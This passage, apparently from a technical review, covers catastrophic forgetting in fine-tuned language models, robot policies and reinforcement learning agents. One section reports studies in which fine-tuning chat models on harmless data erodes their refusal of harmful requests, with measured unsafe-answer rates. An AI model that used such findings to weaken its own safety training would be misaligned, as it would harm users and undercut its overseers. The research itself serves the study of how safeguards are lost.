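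Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if the new task's curvature bends the path towards sensitive directions. They couldn't measure the bending in real language models because it takes too much computation. They instead tested whether the second-order formula can be used to distinguish harmful datasets from harmless ones. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and put the final weight changes into a compressed version of the Fisher formula, with F measured on safe answers. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that did most harm to the models' safety training mostly had higher scores, with one clear exception. There was no such pattern with LoRA.

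### Collision and erosion

Both formulas treat a task as a single loss, but a language model learns token by token, and a few tokens may do most of the damage. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), Ren, Deng and colleagues apply the first-order formula to pairs of tokens. One is a token u in the new training data. The other is a token o that the policy should go on producing in some old context. With log-probabilities in place of losses, the minus sign disappears:

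$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx \eta\; \nabla \log \pi(o)\cdot\nabla \log \pi(u)$$

Ren and colleagues then split each gradient into parts. At the network's output, training on a token pushes that token's score up by 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down by its own probability. They call this list of pushes the token force, g.

Suppose there are only two tokens, "A" and "To". The policy should answer an exam question with "A" and gives it a probability of 90%, so the force that would reinforce this answer is (+0.1, −0.1). The policy then trains on a maths solution that begins with "To", which it had given a probability of 20%, so the force from this training is (−0.8, +0.8). The dot product of the two forces is −0.16, so training on the solution lowers the probability of "A" on the exam question.

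How much less depends on the rest of the network. Ren and colleagues approximate the whole effect as

$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx \eta\,(g_o\cdot g_u)(h_o\cdot h_u) \;+\; \eta\,(W^\top g_o)\cdot(W^\top g_u)\;S$$

The hidden state h is the list of numbers that the network has computed from the text by its last layer, and the readout W is the matrix that turns it into a score for every token. S measures how similar the two texts look to the earlier layers. The first term matters when the two forces involve the same tokens. The second also connects different tokens if the readout treats them alike, so it spreads interference more widely. (The readout also features in Ren and colleagues' account of lost plasticity.)

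The approximation takes little compute, but its sign is unreliable. The second term's sign is correct about half the time when fine-tuning begins and roughly 70% of the time after 100 updates.

This account suggests that a policy can forget in two ways. In a collision, a few large updates lower the probability of outputs that the policy had strongly favoured. Erosion happens gradually, as thousands of small updates in the same direction add up. For example, training on worked maths solutions keeps reinforcing openings such as "To solve this", until the policy starts that way even when the answer should be a single letter.

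Collisions are easy to flag, because they need a large force. Ren and colleagues define the energy of a training token y as the squared length of its force:

$$E = 1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_j \pi(j)^2$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and E lies between 0 and 2. If the policy gives the training token 1% and some other token 98%, the energy is about 1.94. If it gives the training token 1% and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others, the energy is about 0.98. The training token is equally surprising in both cases, but learning it requires overturning a confident prediction only in the first. If the energy is above 1 + δ, the policy must have given some wrong token a probability of more than δ.

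### Testing the two remedies

Ren and colleagues tried to prevent collisions by skipping high-energy tokens when fine-tuning three language models, with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, on 50,000 worked maths solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 13 to 15 points. Skipping tokens with an energy above 1.8 changed the IFEval scores by −0.2, +2.8 and +0.2 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A threshold of 1.5 changed them by +1.7, −1.3 and +2.6 points, and lowered maths scores by up to 2.6 points. With a threshold of 1.0, the models were no better at maths than before fine-tuning.

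In these results, moderate thresholds recovered little of the loss and did not always improve retention, so Ren and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the improvement is consistent. The 1.5 threshold did, however, raise scores on two further sets of general questions for all three models. There may have been few collisions to prevent, because another language model had written the maths solutions. A related method, which gives confident conflicts less weight, made no difference to one model's exam scores at the normal learning rate but raised them by 1.1 points at five times that rate. This fits the theory, since larger updates should make collisions more damaging, but the researchers acknowledge that a higher learning rate also magnifies everything else.

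The evidence for erosion is stronger. Qwen3-4B ignored an instruction to reply with only A, B, C or D on 11% of exam questions before fine-tuning and 64% afterwards. More than half of its replies after fine-tuning put the answer in a box, as the maths solutions did. It had lost hardly any knowledge. When the researchers extracted the chosen letter from each reply, 68.1% were right, compared with 69.4% before. Skipping tokens above 1.8 left the share of replies that ignored the instruction at 65%.

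The proposed remedy is to make the new training data look different from the prompts on which the model should keep its old behaviour. Ren and colleagues replaced the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" in the maths data with "Problem:" and "Result:", then tested the models on exam questions with each pair of labels. The table gives the percentage of replies that ignored the instruction.

| Model | Before fine-tuning, usual labels | Trained and tested with usual labels | Trained with new labels, tested with usual ones | Trained and tested with new labels |
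|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.9 | 88.1 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

Changing the labels in the training data, two words of formatting, halved the damage in two of the models but barely helped in the smallest. All three learned the maths as well as they had with the original labels, to within 0.7 points. The damage had largely moved to prompts with the new labels. The remedy also works only if the developer knows which prompts to protect and can keep the new data looking different from them.

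### How harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two chat models on examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. With 100 examples, their settings amount to only 25 updates. They measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

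| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe answers | 6% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | 69% | 55% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe answers | 7% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | 74% | 70% | 51% |

Training Llama on about 10,000 extra refusal examples reduced its unsafe answers to zero, but then fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples raised them to 60%. Fine-tuning the original Llama with LoRA kept unsafe answers to 2% after 100 examples, but they rose to 45% after 5,000.

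Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability after training on 100 examples as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and Llama lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing after 100 examples and almost all of it after 5,000.

This is interference by definition, because updates on other data changed how the models respond to harmful requests, but the kind of interference is less clear. Earlier researchers had blamed a minority of examples whose gradients conflict strongly with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, chosen by two ranking methods. Randomly chosen examples led to 76% unsafe answers, compared with 53% for the first method and 67% for the second. For the version of Llama with the most refusal training, however, examples chosen by the second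 method did more damage than random ones (71% against 63%). They conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage is but isn't needed for it.

Their experiment rules out the idea that a few bad examples cause all the damage, but first-order interference remains possible. The ranking is relative, so even the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may conflict with refusing. Gradients do seem to help find the worst examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses them to trace weakened safety back to innocent-looking training data, and lists failed tool calls and direct responses among the possible sources.

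Erosion could explain why even the mildest selection does harm. Nearly every Alpaca answer starts by doing what the user asked, so each one may push slightly against starting with a refusal. Ren and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the results of Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, three times on each of five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs on Alpaca, in 18 and 15 runs on two other sets of instructions, and in none on medical exam questions. Maths problems caused a rise that large in only one of the seven models, but there it was 23 to 35 points, which erosion by format doesn't obviously explain.

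The fine-tuned models still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each original model's internal state to recognise harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as it had on the original model in all 138 versions they tested, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

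Guo and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning disrupts the path from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 97% of its preference for refusing, but this is weak evidence because those activations almost completely determine the next token, so a high recovery was almost guaranteed. Their retraining results are more informative. Retraining on 10 refusal examples eliminated the unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Hetherington and Seidenberg saw the same rapid relearning in much smaller networks. However, a model that had learned to refuse everything would also give no unsafe answers.

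Longer fine-tuning may damage a network's internal representations as well as its behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

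## Why small datasets cause overfitting, and how to know when to stop

Long fine-tuning on a small dataset shows the network the same examples many times. If the batch size is the number of examples averaged in each update,

$$\text{passes through the data} = \frac{\text{updates}\times\text{batch size}}{\text{examples}}$$

Fifty recordings of the kitchen drawer, at 200 camera frames each, make 10,000 examples. With a batch size of 32, one pass through the data takes about 313 updates, so 20,000 updates make 64 passes. With 5,000 recordings, the same run wouldn't finish one pass. The repetition is even greater than 64 passes suggests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

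In the early passes, most of the gradient comes from what the recordings have in common, such as reaching for the handle. Once the network has learned that, most of the remaining error lies in details of single recordings, like a wobble of the operator's hand. The network can reduce this error by relying on accidental features. For example, if only one recording has a shadow across the cabinet, the network can use it to identify that recording and reproduce its movements. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help with other cabinets.

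The weights also keep changing. In the earlier two-weight example, training ended when the prediction was exact, but a policy that outputs probabilities never gives a recorded action a probability of exactly 100%, so there is always some loss left to reduce. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. Such updates teach the policy almost nothing about drawers, but they can move the weights further from the base policy and do more damage to old skills.

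### Compounding errors in cloned policies

A cloned policy learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered. After one slightly wrong movement, the camera shows something no recording contains, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

If a task takes 100 movements and the policy gets 1% of them wrong in familiar situations, it will average one wrong movement per attempt as long as mistakes don't affect later movements. If the first mistake instead puts the policy in an unfamiliar situation where every later movement is also wrong, the average is 37. When mistakes are rarer, doubling the length of the task in this second case roughly quadruples the average number of wrong movements. The loss on a recording doesn't measure this effect, because every frame comes from a situation the demonstrator reached rather than one the policy's own mistakes would have led to.

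*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation back to Pomerleau in 1988, and notes that compounding seems milder when states and actions are discrete. When movements are continuous, the deviation itself can grow. If each movement enlarges it by 5%, an error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some tasks errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the policy closely matches the expert in situations the expert encountered, and that longer demonstrations don't help. These are worst cases, but policies trained on small datasets are probably more prone to the problem, since fifty clean recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes.

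### Overrated actions in offline value learning

Policies that learn a score for each action from stored attempts can also overestimate actions nobody tried. The training target in QT-Opt, the method behind the grasping robot, includes the highest score among all possible next movements, even untried ones. Suppose ten untried movements would each succeed half the time, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.81 instead of 0.5. Training then uses this inflated value to update the scores of the movements that came before.

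A robot that keeps collecting data will try a movement it has overrated, fail, and lower that movement's score. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that offline training lacks this correction, and that the problem is worse with smaller datasets because they leave out more of the possible actions. Julian and colleagues collected no new grasps during training, so overrated movements may have contributed to the late collapse of their 400-grasp policy.

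The usual remedy is pessimism. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowers the scores of highly rated actions, and proves that in simple cases the result is a lower bound on the policy's true value. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes the targets from actions whose scores are less uncertain. Some form of pessimism is still the field's dominant design principle, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, pessimism can make the policy reject a good movement only because the dataset doesn't contain it.

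### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, the quantities that a network's earlier layers compute from its input. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) studied image classifiers with a new, untrained output layer, or head, on top of pretrained layers. The head makes large errors at first, and gradient updates change the features to reduce these errors, even though the head caused them.

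In their linear version, B is the matrix that computes the features, v is the head, and the prediction is v·(Bx). If e is the target minus the prediction, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_B = -2e\,v\,x^\top$$

Training changes the features of the training inputs, and the head adapts to these changed features. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input x, however, the product xᵀu is zero, so training does not change the features of u.

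Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained feature already computes this sum. The head multiplies the feature by a single number that starts at zero, and the only training input is (1, 0), with target 1. Training the head alone brings that number to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. If the feature and head train together in tiny steps, the feature's weight on x₁ grows from 1 to 1.27 and the head only reaches 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model fits its training data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model answers 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

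Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good features and a badly initialised head, the error outside the training data stays above a certain level throughout training, so stopping early cannot bring it below that level. They also compared three ways of adapting real networks, with these average accuracies in percent.

| | Same kind of images as in training | Shifted test sets, such as sketches instead of photographs |
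|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Even when they used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, training the whole network reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training just the head. Their measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. The training sets had at least 20,000 images, so feature distortion isn't only a small-data problem.

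The same problem occurs when engineers build a VLA by attaching an untrained action expert, the part that outputs movements, to a vision-language model. *APT* (2026) reports that training the two together distorts the pretrained language representations. A common remedy is to stop the action expert's gradients from reaching the rest of the model. *APT* instead pretrains the action expert on images and movements before adding language, an approach similar to training the head first.

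A finished VLA already has a trained action expert, so fine-tuning it should cause less distortion of this kind. Freezing the rest of the model would prevent the distortion altogether, but it can also lower success on the new tasks, by an amount that depends on the model. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, froze the vision-language part of several VLAs and fine-tuned the remainder on LIBERO-Long. Success fell from 85% to 30% for Physical Intelligence's π0 and from 98% to 47% for its successor, π0.5. Three recent versions of NVIDIA's GR00T changed by at most 6 points, probably because NVIDIA had also kept this part largely frozen in pretraining, though the models differ in other ways too. Chand and Villa Floran tested only the new tasks, so their results don't show how much freezing protects old skills.

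### More demonstrations or more passes

The number of demonstrations a VLA needs also depends heavily on its pretraining. Chand and Villa Floran found that five of their six models reached 97–99% success on LIBERO-Spatial with all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, five per task, success ranged from 31% to 94%. They report results from each run's best checkpoint (saved copy of the weights), chosen by its success on the test episodes, so these figures reflect a better stopping rule than an engineer with a real robot would have.

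Kripner and Straka (2026) separated the effects of data and training length in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*. They fine-tuned π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares with a simulated arm, and tested each policy 1,000 times. All the policies below had 165,000 updates, so those trained on smaller datasets made many more passes over their data.

| Demonstrations | Passes, approximately | Success |
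|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 316 | 32 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 3,200 | 3 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 60% |

New demonstrations helped far more than repeated ones, but further passes didn't lower success by more than the noise on any dataset, however small. Kripner and Straka didn't test any other skill.

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did test other skills in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, and their results look worse. They took a VLA that had learned 117 LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of a new one. With more updates, it got steadily worse at the old tasks, and eventually it could get worse at the new one too. At every checkpoint, success was much lower when they moved the objects, added distractors or changed the background. Carefully tuning the learning rate and training length didn't remove the overfitting,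 so they propose averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

The two studies differ on whether long training harms performance on the new task. One possible reason is that the chess demonstrations covered different pairs of squares, while Yadav and colleagues' recordings differed only slightly in object positions. The learning rate may also matter. One of Kripner and Straka's policies succeeded 29% of the time when saved at a constant learning rate, and 60% after a short final stage in which the rate fell to zero. The learning rate can therefore explain part of an apparent decline late in training.

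Several other studies report damage outside the training data:

- In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy fine-tuned only on picking up objects never succeeded at placing them. It also picked up a green cube when the instruction was to take the purple one.
- *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) found that slightly rewording the instructions lowered the success of two VLAs.
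- *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) measured how often π0.5 succeeded with the object that the instruction specified. On three tasks, this fell by 6 to 15 points after fine-tuning on human demonstrations from a dataset the model had already trained on, and by 47 to 92 points after fine-tuning on scripted ones.

With language models, the evidence on repetition conflicts more sharply. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples of a customer's task for one to eight passes. The loss on examples kept out of training was lowest after about two passes and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks. The task score held steady or improved through all eight passes. But scores on IFEval, the test of following general instructions, fell with more passes in about half the cases. In one bad case, the score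 was 78% before fine-tuning, 73% after two passes and 34% after eight. LoRA didn't prevent this. They built the training data to satisfy the same automatic judge that scored the task, which may make long training look better than it is. They recommend fresh examples over repeated passes.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for long worked solutions. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 17% on three reasoning tests after one pass over 51,200 solutions, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Both runs made 51,200 updates, each on one example. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, as the share that reached an end rose from 24% to 89%. But too many passes hurt a smaller model, which scored 29% after eight passes and 12% after 128, again with the same number of updates.

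These results conflict less than they appear to. O'Neill and colleagues prefer fresh data mainly because it lowers the held-out loss, but Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy improved while this loss rose. The training data probably matters too. A few examples may be enough for a model that can already reason and only needs to learn how to lay out an answer, whereas the chess robot had to learn where the squares were.

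Kopiczko and colleagues also report less forgetting on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, after many passes over 200 solutions than after the same number of updates on new ones. This is consistent with the decline on IFEval. They scored MMLU from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so a model could do well on it even after becoming worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues' maths models similarly kept their knowledge but didn't use the required answer format.

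### When to stop

The textbook rule is to hold out some examples and stop training when the loss on them starts to rise. Kripner and Straka trained a policy on 100 demonstrations, and following this rule would have ended training after about 2,000 updates, before the policy had ever succeeded. By the end of training, the held-out loss had more than doubled, but the policy's success rate had risen to 10%.

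Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, offers an explanation for why loss on held-out demonstrations can rise without the robot's movements getting worse. Many robot policies, including π0.5, produce a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Their loss measures how well they remove noise at every noise level, but the robot carries out only the final movement. As a policy memorises its training demonstrations, it can get worse at removing noise on new ones while its final movements improve. In two types of policy that Cowling trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, held-out loss rose two- to fivefold, while the error in the movements stayed about level or fell by up to 29%.

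Cowling therefore recommends stopping when the movement error levels off. This is plausible but untested, because Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot. Movement error has also been a poor predictor of which policies succeed. In Kripner and Straka's simulations, policies with errors of 22 to 24 mm had success rates from 8% to 48%. Of the five kinds of policy Cowling compared at 200 demonstrations, the one with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 real attempts across all dataset sizes. Its arm usually stayed in the rest position, a failure that can't appear in the demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved. For SmolVLA, a small VLA, movement error did predict success well in the attempts where the arm had started moving.

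Each held-out recording also leaves one fewer for training, which matters when there are only 50. Holding out more may not help. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) set aside 30% of the data and found that validation loss was no better at picking good policies. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) scores only the critical moments of a task, which matches real success more closely, but it can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way nobody demonstrated.

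Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping once the model predicts nearly every training token correctly, a rule that needs no held-out data. This was slightly late for their smallest model, which did best when it predicted 96% of tokens correctly and had already declined at 99.9%. The rule also doesn't measure whether the model has kept its old skills.

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from attempts that other policies made. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, developed a version for tasks that simply succeed or fail. They prove that

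$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - T(\varepsilon + c)$$

where T is the number of movements, ε is the average chance that the policy makes success impossible with its next movement, and c is the largest chance that bad luck does so. If ε is 2% and c is zero, a task of ten movements succeeds at least 80% of the time. For 100 movements, the bound is below zero and therefore useless.

ε is hard to measure because a failed attempt doesn't show which movement made success impossible. But every movement in a successful attempt must have left success possible. Irpan and colleagues' most accurate measure on real grasping is therefore the network's average score for movements in successful attempts minus its average score for all movements. Across 15 grasping policies, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success.

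That is far better than held-out loss, but the test was easier because the policies' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, whereas neighbouring checkpoints differ much less. The measure did follow success during training in simulation, for a policy that had learned from 100,000 grasps. The real-robot test used 4,000 validation attempts, five times as many as Julian and colleagues' largest fine-tuning dataset. Collecting them at their pace of 100 grasps an hour would take 40 hours, although the same attempts can be used to evaluate every checkpoint. The method also needs failed attempts and a network that scores actions, so it doesn't work for a policy cloned from successful demonstrations.

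For conservative Q-learning, *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a stopping rule that requires no extra attempts. The engineer tracks the average score the network assigns to the recorded actions and keeps the checkpoint where this average peaks, before overfitting sets in. The rule is valid only while the method's pessimism is working, because otherwise the network may be overrating actions outside the data.

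Trials on the real system measure success directly and use up no training data, but they take time. At 100 grasps an hour, testing ten checkpoints 50 times each takes five hours, while collecting 800 new grasps takes eight. Testing each checkpoint only ten times would take one hour and could reveal a collapse, but the margin of error, up to about ±30 percentage points, would hide a gradual decline. The best score will also be partly due to luck, so that checkpoint needs a fresh test.

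When data is scarce, it therefore makes sense to test only two or three checkpoints, each after lowering the learning rate to zero, and to use some of the attempts for changed conditions and old tasks. For the drawer, giving two checkpoints 25 attempts at each of three tests (the original cabinet, a moved cabinet and the mugs) would take 150 attempts.

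## How a policy loses skills in situations it stops visiting

When reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own attempts, the data cover only the situations the policy reaches. The policy can therefore lose skills that the new task itself requires.

Suppose the kitchen arm can already pick up mugs, and its new task is to take a mug out of the stiff drawer. At first it can't open the drawer, so every attempt ends there. Thousands of updates on data with no mugs change weights that the mug skill also depends on. By the time the arm can open the drawer, it may no longer be able to pick up the mug and may have to relearn how.

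Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, call this "forgetting of pre-trained capabilities". They divide a task's situations, or states, into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. The policy loses skill in far states through ordinary interference, but those states are missing from the training data because the policy itself fails in the close ones. Unlike most forgetting, this matters even to an engineer who cares only about the new task, because that task requires the lost skill. The damage is easy to overlook, because a policy that eventually relearns the skill may end with a normal success rate, and the only sign is that pretraining saved no time.

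Two kinds of gap can lead a policy to forget skills during fine-tuning. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy is good in far states, which come late in the task, but never learned the close ones, which come early. An example is a robot arm that can handle mugs but not drawers. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do the whole task. The copy's small errors compound, so it rarely reaches the far states, and its skill there can decay while reinforcement learning corrects its behaviour in the close ones.

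### An example with two states

Wołczyk and colleagues' smallest example has one near state, where the agent starts, and one far state. From the near state, the agent moves to the far state with probability θ and earns 1. Otherwise it stays and earns r₀. In the far state it stays with probability f and earns 1, or else returns and earns r₁. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the most the agent can earn is 10. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and f depends on it, so any change to the near-state behaviour also changes the far-state behaviour. The expected total from the near state is

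$$v = 10\cdot\frac{\theta + r_0(1-\theta)(1-0.9f) + 0.9\,\theta\, r_1(1-f)}{1-0.9f+0.9\,\theta}$$

For the state coverage gap, r₀ is 0, r₁ is −1 and f = 2|θ − 0.5|. Pretraining takes place only in the far state and ends at θ = 0, where f is 1 and the agent always stays, which is the correct behaviour there. Fine-tuning then starts from the near state and uses gradient ascent on v. The last column shows what the value would be if the far-state behaviour stayed perfect while θ changed.

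| θ | f | Value | Value if f stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.77 | 7.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 | 9.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.37 | 9.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Training stops at θ = 0.11 with a value of 2.22, because a small step in either direction lowers the value. Without the interference, the value would have kept rising to 10. At θ = 0, the slope of the value is the same in both columns because the agent never visits the far state, so its first update does not reflect the damage there.

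The example of the imperfect cloning gap is less convincing. In it, r₀ is 0.99 and r₁ is 0, and f dips only slightly, from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.95 at θ = 0.975, before climbing back to 1 at θ = 1. (The paper's text swaps the formulas for f in the two examples, but its figure captions are right.) The expert has θ = 1 and earns 10. A copy with θ = 0.95 earns 9.58, and the gradient leads it away from the expert, to θ = 0.08 and a value of 9.93. A small copying error can therefore send training towards a very different policy. But the agent's chance of staying in the far state rises from 95.1% to 99.6%. The agent does lose the habit of going there, but its reward ends up less than 1% below the expert's.

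How badly two skills interfere also depends on how the policy learned them. In another toy task, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and its preference for going right is w times the observation plus a constant b. Pretraining covers only the way back. If the agent learned to go left mainly through w, its preference reverses on the way out. If it relied mainly on b, it prefers left in both directions, and learning to walk right on the way out undoes what it learned for the way back. A small c makes the agent rely on b, and Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was small. They also found more when the apple was further away, since the agent then took longer to reach the part it knew.

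### Matching the old policy on old states or new ones

The remedies they tested come from research on catastrophic forgetting. Two of them add a loss that pulls the new policy towards the base policy, measured in both cases by KL(base‖new). They differ only in the states on which they measure it:

$$L_\text{cloning} = \underset{\text{stored states}}{\text{average}}\; \text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$$

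$$L_\text{kickstarting} = \underset{\text{states the new policy visits}}{\text{average}}\; \text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$$

The cloning loss requires states recorded before fine-tuning, whereas kickstarting needs only a copy of the base policy to run on the states the new policy visits. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried restricting the weights directly with elastic weight consolidation. In the robot experiment, they tried keeping old attempts in the training data.

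### Known skills at the end of the task

The robot experiment is the cleanest test of the state coverage gap. A simulated arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in a single attempt. The base policy could always do the last two but had never practised the first two. After fine-tuning with the cloning loss, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time, or about 95% per stage if the stages were equally hard. Plain fine-tuning and training a new network from scratch both did much worse, with almost indistinguishable results.

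Each stage had its own output layer, so the damage must have happened in the layers that all four stages shared. After 100,000 time steps of plain fine-tuning, the success rate at pushing around the wall had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave some of the correct movements a high probability. By 500,000 steps, it gave the correct movements a low probability on all the recorded attempts. The network eventually relearned the stage with a different policy.

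Results from reordering the stages support this explanation. When the two familiar stages came first, there was no forgetting, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better. Another test put one to four unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones. A score of 0 meant the policy learned a familiar stage no faster than a new network, and 1 meant it succeeded from the start. On pushing around the wall, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 after one unfamiliar stage and 0.00 after four. The decline is uncertain because the interval for the 0.18 runs from −0.19 to 0.43, but the cloning loss scored between 0.93 and 0.98 throughout. With only 100 stored examples, the cloning loss kept most of its benefit, though performance dipped further early in training.

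Experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game with very sparse rewards, gave similar results. The player crosses a maze of rooms full of traps, and the base policy had trained only from Room 7 onward. Fine-tuning started from Room 1, and the agent took about 20 million time steps to reach Room 7. During that time, in tests that started in Room 7, the plain fine-tuned policy's success rate dropped considerably. It partly recovered once the agent began visiting the room again, but never returned to the base policy's level. With the cloning loss, success in Room 7 stayed roughly constant and the agent scored higher overall. The researchers repeated this with three other starting rooms, and the cloning loss prevented the drop in all but Room 14, where the agent still scored higher with it.

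Kickstarting failed completely in both experiments because its loss applies only to states the new policy visits. Early in training, these are all close states, where the base policy has never learned anything useful. In the robot task, the loss would penalise the arm for hammering differently from a policy that was never trained to hammer. The loss also does nothing to protect the skills worth keeping, because those are used in far states, which the new policy doesn't yet visit.

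### NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with more than 50 levels, generated anew for each game. The base policy, by Tuyls and colleagues, had 33 million weights and learned by copying 115 billion moves of AutoAscend, a hand-written bot. AutoAscend regularly gets several levels down, but the policy rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore treat NetHack as an imperfect cloning gap, with the first level as the close states and everything below it as the far states. They fine-tuned the policy with reinforcement learning on the game's score and tested the final policies on 1,000 games per run, always playing a human monk.

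| | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5,218 | – |
| New network, no pretraining | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With the cloning loss | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

In NetHack, plain fine-tuning erased nearly 90% of the base policy's score, while kickstarting doubled it. Kickstarting trains the new policy to copy the base policy in the states the new policy visits. This suits NetHack because the base policy already plays the first level reasonably well. Copying it keeps the agent alive long enough to reach deeper levels, where the kickstarting loss also applies.

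Kickstarting still can't protect a skill the agent doesn't get to use. One branch of the dungeon contains Sokoban, a set of box-pushing puzzles that earn no immediate points but unlock valuable equipment. The researchers started each policy from the point where AutoAscend first entered Sokoban in 200 saved games. The kickstarted policy had trouble retaining its skill at the puzzles because it encountered none of them early in training. The policy with the cloning loss kept training on them through about 8,000 stored AutoAscend games.

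The cloning loss nevertheless gave a lower overall score, and the choice of states may not be the only reason. Wołczyk and colleagues kept the cloning loss at full strength but let the strength of the kickstarting loss halve about every 35,000 updates, so the kickstarted policy gradually became free to improve on the base.

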